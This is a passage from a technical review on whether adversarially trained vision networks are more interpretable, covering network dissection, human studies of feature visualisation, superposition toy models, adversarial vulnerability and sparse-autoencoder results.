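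The robust networks contain fewer units that detect recognisable objects than standard networks do, even though they rely heavily on shape, as people do. The researchers measured this with network dissection, which compares the region of an image where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled with about 1,400 concepts. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept.

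In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. Across the three architectures, 10% to 15% of the units shifted to detecting colours or textures, often with larger increases in the higher layers. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors than the standard one, but 40 more sky detectors and 12 more ceiling detectors.

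The same shift can occur without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained only on images with their natural textures replaced. It classified images by shape 81% of the time, and it too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed both changes. So the loss of object detectors may come from discouraging the network from using ImageNet's natural textures, whether through adversarial training or another method.

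#### Texture detectors in a network that prefers shape

Robust networks rely on shape but have more texture detectors, which seems odd. To find out what these units do, the researchers switched off one unit at a time and counted how many shape-based and texture-based answers changed. Switching off texture units in the standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones, but in the robust AlexNet it changed about the same number of each. For example, switching off one unit labelled "banded" in the robust network changed 17 shape-based answers and 19 texture-based ones. The unit helped the network recognise knives and bottles by either shape or texture.

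A label such as "banded" therefore leaves out much of what the unit contributes. Chen and colleagues make this point, and it also applies to their own counts, which are based on the concept in a fixed list that best matches each unit. That concept may be a poor guide to the unit's role in the network.

#### How much more selective are the units?

The researchers also counted how many concepts each unit detected with a score of at least 0.01. The average was 22.4 in the robust AlexNet and 26.1 in the standard one, a modest drop of 14%. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. The threshold is very low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share just 2% of their area. The drop is evidence that robust units are somewhat more selective, but a unit that detects 22 concepts at this threshold isn't obviously monosemantic.

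The example images are more persuasive than the averages. Units labelled "striped" in the robust AlexNet responded to edges, bars, grids and zebras, while some in the standard AlexNet also responded to curly patterns or dog faces.

The first-layer filters were also visibly smoother, and adding noise to a photograph hardly changed the smoothness of their output. Averaged over all layers, a measure of how sharply neighbouring weights differ fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. Filters didn't become smoother in every network, since the same measure rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0.

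Chen and colleagues suggest that robust networks need more units to compute an equally complex function, because each unit does something simpler. If so, single units have shorter descriptions, but an explanation of a whole decision has to include more units. Network dissection can't show whether the simpler units make up for the larger number needed in each explanation.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

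Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest test with people in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They mainly tested whether larger models and datasets make units easier to understand, but one of their nine models was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which they compared with the standard version.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The 18 reference images were ImageNet photographs in one condition and synthetic images from feature visualisation in the other. The researchers picked 84 units at random from layers throughout each model and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses from online workers and analysed the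 76,000 that passed their attention checks.

Participants who saw photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Assuming participants either know the answer or guess, 80% correct means they knew it in 60% of trials. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant benefit from any design choice they tested, including adversarial training. But they planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points.

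With synthetic images, however, people did substantially and significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. The robust model also scored significantly higher than every other model in this condition except GoogLeNet. The researchers left out the two vision transformers because they had no satisfactory way to make visualisations for them. The result supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim about feature visualisation and extends it to hidden layers and to people not involved in the research.

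But photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images even for the robust model. This suggests that adversarial training mostly improved the synthetic images. If it had made the units themselves much easier to understand, people should have done better with photographs too. A researcher who already has a large set of photographs would gain little from the better synthetic images.

Accuracy may also explain part of the difference. Scores with synthetic images tended to fall as a model's accuracy on ImageNet rose, and a robust ResNet-50 is less accurate than a standard one. GoogLeNet, the one model that the robust ResNet-50 didn't significantly beat, is an old network with an accuracy of about 70%. The study included only one robust model, so it can't separate the effect of robustness from that of lower accuracy.

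Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that were active on fewer images had higher scores, as they might if more selective units were easier to predict. They found no meaningful relationship, so a unit can respond rarely and still be hard to predict. However, being active on few images isn't quite the same as responding to few kinds of thing, which is what Chen and colleagues measured.

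#### Less extreme images

All these scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among the strongest and weakest activators in ImageNet. The researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for two models, the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on image–caption pairs. They took one photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations and the other from the matching percentile at the low end. The reference images still came from the extremes.

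Performance dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and was close to chance there with synthetic references. This is not a demanding test, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. The researchers also plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found that they tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. A separate peak would have suggested that the strongest images activate a unit for a different reason, which would make the reference images the wrong guide and the drop less worrying.

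People had therefore learned what activates a unit most, but not much about how it behaves the rest of the time. Unfortunately, the experiment did not include the robust ResNet-50, which would have been the more useful comparison. Most activations in ordinary use are moderate, and if robust units are more selective, the advantage might show up there even though it doesn't at the extremes.

### Can feature visualisations of robust models be trusted?

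The clearest advantage of robust models in these experiments depends on feature visualisation, which has its own problems. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will while leaving its behaviour on photographs nearly the same.

One of their methods adds a few extra units. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. The researchers train a small detector $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and then build a new unit $A$:

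$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

$k$ is a large constant, say 100. On a photograph with $D = 3$ and $F = 7$, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is 0, $C$ is 7, and $A$ has the same activation as the feather unit. During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0, so with the same values of $D$ and $F$, $B$ is 3, $C$ is 0, and $A$ has the same activation as the donut unit. The search for an image that activates $A$ therefore produces a donut, although $A$ responds to feathers on every real photograph.

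The method works whenever the detector can tell synthetic images from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on a robust ResNet-50 trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Their detector, trained on a standard network's visualisations, still classified 99.2% of images correctly. More recognisable visualisations therefore don't protect against this kind of tampering.

Their other method adds a term to each unit that stays at zero until the activation is higher than photographs normally produce. On a standard ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units in a layer nearly identical visualisations and left the network's accuracy unchanged. The robust network was slightly harder to manipulate, because photographs and visualisations activated its units to more similar levels, and for some units a photograph produced the higher activation. The researchers still made its visualisations nearly identical,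 but they had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy slightly, from 63.92% to 63.78%. The smaller activation gap does suggest that a robust network's visualisations are closer to its normal inputs, at least in how strongly they activate units.

Because most people studying a network don't have to worry about tampering, Geirhos and colleagues also compared how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes visualisations and photographs. They took visualisations of the output units, whose meaning is known, and measured which hidden units each one activated. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the activations from a class's visualisation were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. They did not run this check on a robust network, which would be a good way to find out whether robust visualisations are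 more faithful or only better looking.

#### When a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative

According to the same paper, one can conclude very little about a unit from its most and least activating inputs. This is true for most kinds of function, including neural networks in general, because two functions can have the same maximum and minimum and behave quite differently everywhere else.

One exception might favour robust models, which tend to have smaller Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit of distance in the input. If $L$ is known and small enough, a visualisation can help with the basic task of determining whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

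The required $L$ is very small. Suppose the input is a single number and a unit's activation is 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. Then $L$ must be at least 1 for the activation to get from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the question has no reliable answer once $L$ reaches 2. At $L = 2$, the activation at the midpoint could be anything from 0 to 1. At $L = 1.5$, the activation must be below one half for inputs under 1/3 and above one half for inputs over 2/3, but for inputs between 1/3 and 2/3 it could be above or below one half. So even this weak guarantee requires a function that rises almost in a straight line from its minimum to its maximum.

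Adversarial training only limits how much the loss can rise close to the training images, while the theorem requires a limit on a single unit over all possible inputs. A hidden unit that does anything complicated seems unlikely to meet that condition.

A looser connection between smoothness and readability is more plausible. Geirhos and colleagues took 84 GoogLeNet units with human scores from the earlier experiment and measured how much the gradient changed direction between successive steps of a visualisation search. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of the search had higher human scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between change in direction and score). The straightness of the whole search path did not correlate with the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's work on decision boundaries suggests that gradients change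 more slowly in robust networks, which may partly explain why people do better with those networks' visualisations.

### Automated scores and later tests

Human experiments are too expensive to cover many networks. The one with nine models cost about $12,000 and tested 767 units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. For each trial, they calculated how much more the strongly activating photograph resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones. They then subtracted the same quantity for the weakly activating photograph. A large difference means a person could probably match the photographs correctly. They converted this difference into a probability of a correct match and averaged it over 20 trials to get the unit's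 score.

The scores track human performance closely, with correlations of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 across units. An experiment with 236 new participants also confirmed the scores' predictions of which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as references. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. This trend alone would predict a higher score for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one. In their plotted ranking, however, the robust ResNet-50 appears to rank below the standard one. One pair of networks isn't enough to conclude that adversarial training makes units harder to understand,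 but this result is consistent with the human results with photographs, which also showed no clear benefit.

The link between accuracy and interpretability is uncertain. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced automated measures of how clear, redundant and polysemantic units are. By these measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable, which is the opposite of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The paper also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made units' concepts clearer but more redundant, and that a penalty encouraging sparse activations improved interpretability overall. Training directly for interpretable units might therefore work better than relying on robustness to produce them.

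The most recent large human study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), asked 377 people to predict where in a new image a feature would be active, or to describe what the feature represents. It covered six vision transformers, none of them adversarially trained. Models pretrained for general use were consistently less interpretable than ordinary classifiers of the same size, but interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark. The two tasks would suit a comparison of robust and standard networks well, since they require more than choosing between two extreme images.

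That study tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units, and there is evidence that some directions in a layer's activations are easier to interpret than its units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activation vectors from an early layer of a ResNet-50 into clusters and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. The photographs furthest along one of these directions resembled each other more than the top photographs for a single unit did. This held even when they built the directions only from the layer's less interpretable units.

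## Why would robustness reduce the overlap between features?

Superposition, in which a layer represents features in overlapping directions, could explain why robustness and interpretability go together. The overlap lets an attacker change the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. Adversarial training penalises this vulnerability, so the network may learn to overlap its features less, which should make them easier to tell apart. Elhage and colleagues briefly suggested this link in their paper on toy models, but they hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability it explains.

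Nearly all the direct evidence comes from tiny networks trained on synthetic data, where researchers choose the features themselves and can calculate every overlap directly from the weights. Nobody can list the features of a real image classifier, so researchers have to use tools such as sparse autoencoders to estimate the overlap.

### The toy model

The toy network's input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

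$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. The network uses the same directions to write features into $h$ and to read them out again, so before the ReLU, output $i$ is

$$\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i$$

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

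Without the ReLU, representing more than $m$ features never lowers the loss, because interference raises it at least as much as representing the extra features reduces it. The ReLU changes this by setting negative values to zero. Suppose features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions and only feature 1 is present. Output 2 is then negative before the ReLU and zero after it, which is correct. A negative bias $b$ removes small positive interference, as the threshold does in the pentagon example. Superposition lowers the loss only when features are sparse, so researchers can control it by choosing $S$. The network represents more features when they are sparser.

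Elhage and colleagues measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/m$. The numerator sums the squared lengths of the feature directions. Represented features have directions of length about 1 and the rest have length about 0, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. A value above 1 means superposition. As sparsity increases, the value stays at 2 over a wide range. In that range, the features form "antipodal" pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions along it.

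This measure works only because of how the toy model is built. In an ordinary ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next would quadruple the first layer's score without changing the network's behaviour. In the toy model, the same matrix encodes and decodes the features, so doubling it would quadruple both the signal and the interference, which would ruin the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for single features that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, and it broadly agrees with this one.

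### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, with an $L_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon$. Before the ReLU, output $i$ changes by $\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)\,\delta_j$. The attacker gets the largest change by making $\delta$ proportional to the overlaps, which moves the output by

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

If feature $i$ has length 1 and overlaps with no other feature, the square root is 1 and the output moves by $\varepsilon$. Each overlap with another feature increases the square root, so the output moves further.

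Suppose 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, meaning that the squared overlaps between any one feature and all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can then move one output by $\sqrt{5}\,\varepsilon$, or about 2.2 times the budget. With 40 features in the same 20 dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4.

Most of the extra movement comes from changes to features that look irrelevant to the target. In the 100-feature case, a feature's overlap with itself is 1, so its squared overlaps with the other 99 add up to 4, and a typical overlap is about 0.2. The best attack changes the target feature by 0.45$\varepsilon$ and each of the others by only about 0.09$\varepsilon$, but together those 99 small changes account for 1.8$\varepsilon$ of the 2.2$\varepsilon$ movement. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument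 about pixels. This effect may also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since they consist of many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

A trained network won't match this illustration exactly. It may not spread its features evenly, the ReLU and bias absorb some of the change, and the loss depends on all the outputs instead of one. The effect also grows slowly, since even 100 features per dimension would give the attacker only a factor of 10 in one layer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argue that the effect builds up in deep networks because an attacker can exploit overlap at every layer. Three layers with a factor of 2.2 each would give a factor of about 11, but only if the worst-case change to each layer's output is also the worst-case change to the next layer's input, which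 isn't guaranteed.

### Does more superposition make the toy network easier to attack?

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by calculating the best attack on each feature from the weights, as above. They limited each attack to 10% of the average input length and used the one that did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

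Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 30 networks, each compressing 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. The share of features present in an input ranged from 10% to 100%. With the same kind of attack as before, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

That attack is designed to move one output as far as possible, which may not increase the total error the most. Gorton and Lewis therefore mainly used a single gradient step, after adding a little noise so that fewer ReLUs would block the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except that it dropped when the features formed antipodal pairs.

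They left this dip unexplained. One possible reason is that a feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other feature, and the overlap is negative. If the attacker raises an absent feature, its partner's output would fall below zero, but the ReLU removes the change, so the partner adds no error. This protection is only partial, because the attacker can still raise an output by pushing its partner's input below zero. Whatever its cause, the dip means that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as on how many there are.

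This comparison also has a problem, because the researchers changed superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, so every network faced different inputs. Networks that learn more features might be easier to attack for reasons other than overlap, such as the attacker having more features to work with. Gorton and Lewis argue that the comparison is, if anything, biased against their result, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through. The attack budget also shrinks with the length of the input vector, from about 0.58 when every feature is present to about 0.18 when 10% are. These points make the result more credible, but a comparison on the same data would be better.

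### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training on a second set of networks at the same sparsity levels, with half of the loss on clean inputs and half on attacked ones. At a given sparsity, these robust networks had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones and were harder to attack. In one pair they examined more closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the standard network. Attacks on the standard network activated many interfering features at once, while the robust network's activity was similarly sparse on clean and attacked inputs.

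This is good evidence that training for robustness reduces overlap, at least in a network this simple. But the robust networks were often harder to attack than you would predict from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others with the same total superposition, which would also fit the dip at antipodal pairs.

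The reduction was also far from complete. In a brief earlier experiment, Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training removed superposition entirely only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input, which is a large perturbation. At ordinary attack sizes, a robust network should have less superposition than a standard one but still plenty of it, so a researcher would still need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate its features.

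#### Which features go?

Features per dimension can fall because a network represents fewer features or because it represents the same ones more weakly. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same 100-feature setup and counted the features each network dropped, meaning those whose direction had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the difference is consistent there. At a sparsity of 0.7 or less, both kinds of network drop most features, and at 0.98 or more, both keep all of them. The experiment shows that the effect exists but gives little idea of how general it is.

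Elimadi attributes the reduced overlap to adversarial training dropping the non-robust features. To test this, Elimadi built data with 30 strong "robust" features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the standard network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

The way the data are generated largely guarantees an exact match. In Elimadi's code, a feature is present when a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds $S$, and that number is also the feature's strength before scaling. At a sparsity of 0.9, the values are roughly as follows.

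| Quantity at sparsity 0.9 | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| A robust feature, when present | 5.4 to 6.0 |
| A non-robust feature, when present | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Average length of an input | 9 |
| Attack budget (10% of that length) | 0.9 |
| Combined length of the non-robust features in a typical input | 0.5 |

The attacker can therefore erase every non-robust feature in a typical input at once and still have budget left. A robust feature is about six times the size of the whole budget, so the attacker can change it only slightly. The network also loses little by dropping the non-robust features, because they are 30 times smaller than the robust ones. The loss squares the errors, so dropping a non-robust feature adds about 900 times less to the loss than dropping a robust one.

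The standard network's results show that adversarial training removed the features, since the network had room for all 100 without it. But they can't show that adversarial training would single out non-robust features when the outcome wasn't already certain. A more useful test would give features a range of strengths on both sides of the budget and see which ones the network keeps. The data also have no labels to predict, so these features aren't non-robust in quite the sense that Ilyas and colleagues use. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup is an approximation.

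Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones the network kept, but the formula in the paper can't produce that comparison. It sums the off-diagonal entries in each row of $WW^\top$, which has one row for each of the 20 hidden dimensions. This gives 20 numbers, but the comparison requires 100, one per feature. $W^\top W$ has the right size, so the mistake may be only in the notation.

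The measure would have problems even with the right matrix. Positive and negative overlaps cancel, so a feature with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 gets the same score as a feature with none. Elimadi also normalised $W$ before measuring overlap. If that means scaling every feature's direction to length 1, the dropped features, with lengths below 0.01, count as much as the rest. Their directions could be almost arbitrary, because the network hardly uses them.

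If the basic explanation is right, though, part of the gain in interpretability comes from the network representing fewer features. This would fit the lower clean accuracy of robust models, which Elhage and colleagues noted as a prediction of the superposition account. Studying a robust model would then do little to help us understand a standard one, since the features that make the standard model hard to interpret may be missing from the robust one.

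### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks that classify an input instead of rebuilding it. In their main toy task, each of $k$ classes has its own group of input numbers, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, usually fewer than $k$, and then computes a score for each class. Because the correct answer depends only on the sums, the researchers can recompute it after an attack and exclude any attack that changed it. With photographs, people have to assume that a small change leaves the correct answer the same.

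Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_c$ the direction from which the network reads the score for class $c$. To change the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker has to raise the second score relative to the first. For a fixed $L_2$ budget, the best change is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The toy networks write and read the evidence for each class along nearly the same direction. The attacker should therefore change the evidence for any other class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$.

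Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 is at (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with this direction is zero, and the best attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the best attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2. The gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2 then moves by 2$\varepsilon$, compared with 1.41$\varepsilon$ in the first case. Both networks have 1.5 classes per dimension, but the attack is more effective on the second.

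The attacks PGD found were close to the predicted ones. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about 0. The match is not very surprising, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two class scores is exactly the predicted direction. The remaining mismatch probably comes mostly from inputs where several wrong classes have similar scores.

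An attack that doesn't use gradients is a better test. Square Attack makes random changes to the input and uses only the network's scores to decide which ones help the attack and should be kept. On the largest toy network, its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the prediction, which is clearly lower but still well above chance.

#### Crowding and vulnerability

Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes and dimensions separately. The table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.2.

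| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When every class can have its own dimension, a change that alters the network's answer should also alter the correct answer. An early version of the paper reported no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts on such networks. Accuracy with one class per dimension is still below 100%, perhaps because these figures also count ordinary mistakes.

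Having more classes can't explain most of the drop, although it could make the task harder in itself. A network with five classes in five dimensions got 92.0% right, while one with six classes in two dimensions got 31.0%. The obvious difference between them is crowding, but crowding isn't the only thing that matters, since the networks with five dimensions did better than those with two at every level of crowding above 1.

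#### Why attacks transfer

The same account would also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. The best attack depends on the overlaps between directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change the overlaps. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, even if none of their units match.

How similarly networks arrange their features depends on the data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points had only weakly similar patterns of overlap, with an average correlation of about 0.17. A global pattern of correlation among the inputs raised this to between 0.80 and 0.92, depending on the network's size. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues'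 explanation that networks trained on similar data share non-robust features, but it suggests that the networks must also arrange their features similarly.

#### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of several classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the layer had between two and ten dimensions. They compared an attack's pattern across classes in the input with its pattern in the narrow layer, leaving out the two classes directly involved in the attack. In a vision transformer with an attack budget of 2/255, the correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. In a ResNet-50, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33, while clean accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 97.2%, so the narrower network's lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the trend.

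Attacks seem to use the overlap between classes when there is a lot of it, but removing the need for overlap made the vision transformer barely more robust. Going from two dimensions to ten raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 13.8% and its clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, so accuracy under attack fell from about 20% of clean accuracy to about 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise along with clean accuracy. The figures also count against the idea that crowding in the last layer makes the classifier vulnerable. Features in earlier layers may still overlap heavily, and the experiment didn't change those layers directly.

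### Vulnerability without superposition

The toy experiments make a good case that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. In the early version of their paper, they attacked a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. The network solves this by turning each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which it represents at right angles to each other. The network has no superposition, but small changes to the input can still corrupt the sines and cosines and produce a wrong answer. None of these attacks worked on networks that had learned different frequencies.

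A training method that guarantees correct answers within a small $L_\infty$ budget then raised this network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 85% at a budget of 0.005. Larger attacks still succeeded in the same way as before. So a network that starts without superposition can still become much more robust, and a gain in robustness isn't by itself evidence of less overlap.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced adversarial examples that work on only one network. The method is like PGD, but each step also favors correct answers from ten other networks trained separately on the same data. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

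Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with these examples, labelling each image as the class after its own. A network trained on them scored only 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer between networks nor give a new network anything useful to learn, which fits their view that these two properties occur together.

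These examples are easier to explain by superposition than by non-robust features. If every network arranges its features somewhat differently, some attacks should exploit overlaps that only one network has, and those attacks wouldn't transfer to other networks. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks rarely transferred between networks with dissimilar arrangements.

Nakkiran's other example is harder to explain by superposition. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped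 after one pass through the data.

Only one feature matters in this task, so the network doesn't need to represent more useful features than it has dimensions. It is vulnerable because it memorises the wrong labels, which forces its output to change sharply between nearly identical images. Superposition could still explain the vulnerability if every memorised image counted as a feature, but then it would be hard to rule anything out as a feature.

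Evidence about the shape of networks is more ambiguous. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones with similar performance and the same number of parameters. A narrow layer has to hold more information per unit to represent as much as a wide one, so one might expect a narrow network to have more superposition and be easier to attack. But a deep network can also spread its features over more layers, so it isn't obvious which network has more superposition if both have the same features and the same total number of units. Until somebody measures their superposition, the comparison isn't evidence for or against the theory.

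The most direct test would be to reduce superposition in a real network without changing anything else, and see whether the network becomes harder to attack. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, so in real networks they could test only the opposite direction, by changing robustness and looking for signs that superposition changed.

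## What do sparse autoencoders find in robust image models?

Two studies have used SAEs to test whether adversarial training changes superposition in image classifiers, and they seem to disagree. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct robust ImageNet models more accurately than standard ones, which they read as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase or decrease the number of features a layer uses, depending on the task and the size of the network. I think much of the disagreement could come from the measures, since neither directly quantifies the overlap between features.

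### Lower reconstruction error on ImageNet

Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 models that other researchers trained on ImageNet with $L_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four main stages, with eight dictionary entries per unit. For their main comparison they used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest entries of the code and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0, so one SAE can't get a lower error by using more entries than another. They standardised each model's activations so that a robust model couldn't get a lower error just by having smaller activations. With $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32, the error was consistently lower for the more robust models.

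Gorton and Lewis give several reasons to expect superposition to raise the error. A layer with more superposition has more features, so a dictionary of fixed size misses more of them. More features are also active on each image, so a fixed $k$ leaves more out. And when directions overlap heavily, the encoder can't easily distinguish an active feature from an absent one with a similar direction, so it sometimes turns on the wrong entry or misses a weak feature. They could think of no change in a network other than a reduction in superposition that would lower the error, and they argue that predicting a surprising result counts in favor of their hypothesis.

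Another possible explanation for the lower error is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each standardised to a variance of 1. If the units vary independently, no direction accounts for more than 1% of the total variance. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.5, a single direction accounts for 50.5% of it, and an SAE can remove about half the error with one active entry. That direction might just represent the image's contrast. In that case, we could not infer from the lower error how many other features the layer has or how much they overlap.

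Some evidence for this kind of change comes from language models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that adversarial training of GPT-2 lowered SAE error by 2.65% and concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which one can measure without an SAE. Elimadi reasonably takes this as confirmation that the representations became simpler, but simpler representations don't necessarily have less overlap.

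Another possible explanation is that robust models, which are less accurate than standard ones on clean images, may keep less information about each image and so leave the SAE less to reconstruct. If they lost whole features, as in Elimadi's toy networks, then superposition did fall, but only because the networks represent fewer features.

Training SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same mean and correlations as each layer's activations would help with the first problem and take fairly little compute. Such data contain no sparse features, so if the data matched to the robust model are still easier to reconstruct by the same margin, the correlations explain the result without any appeal to superposition.

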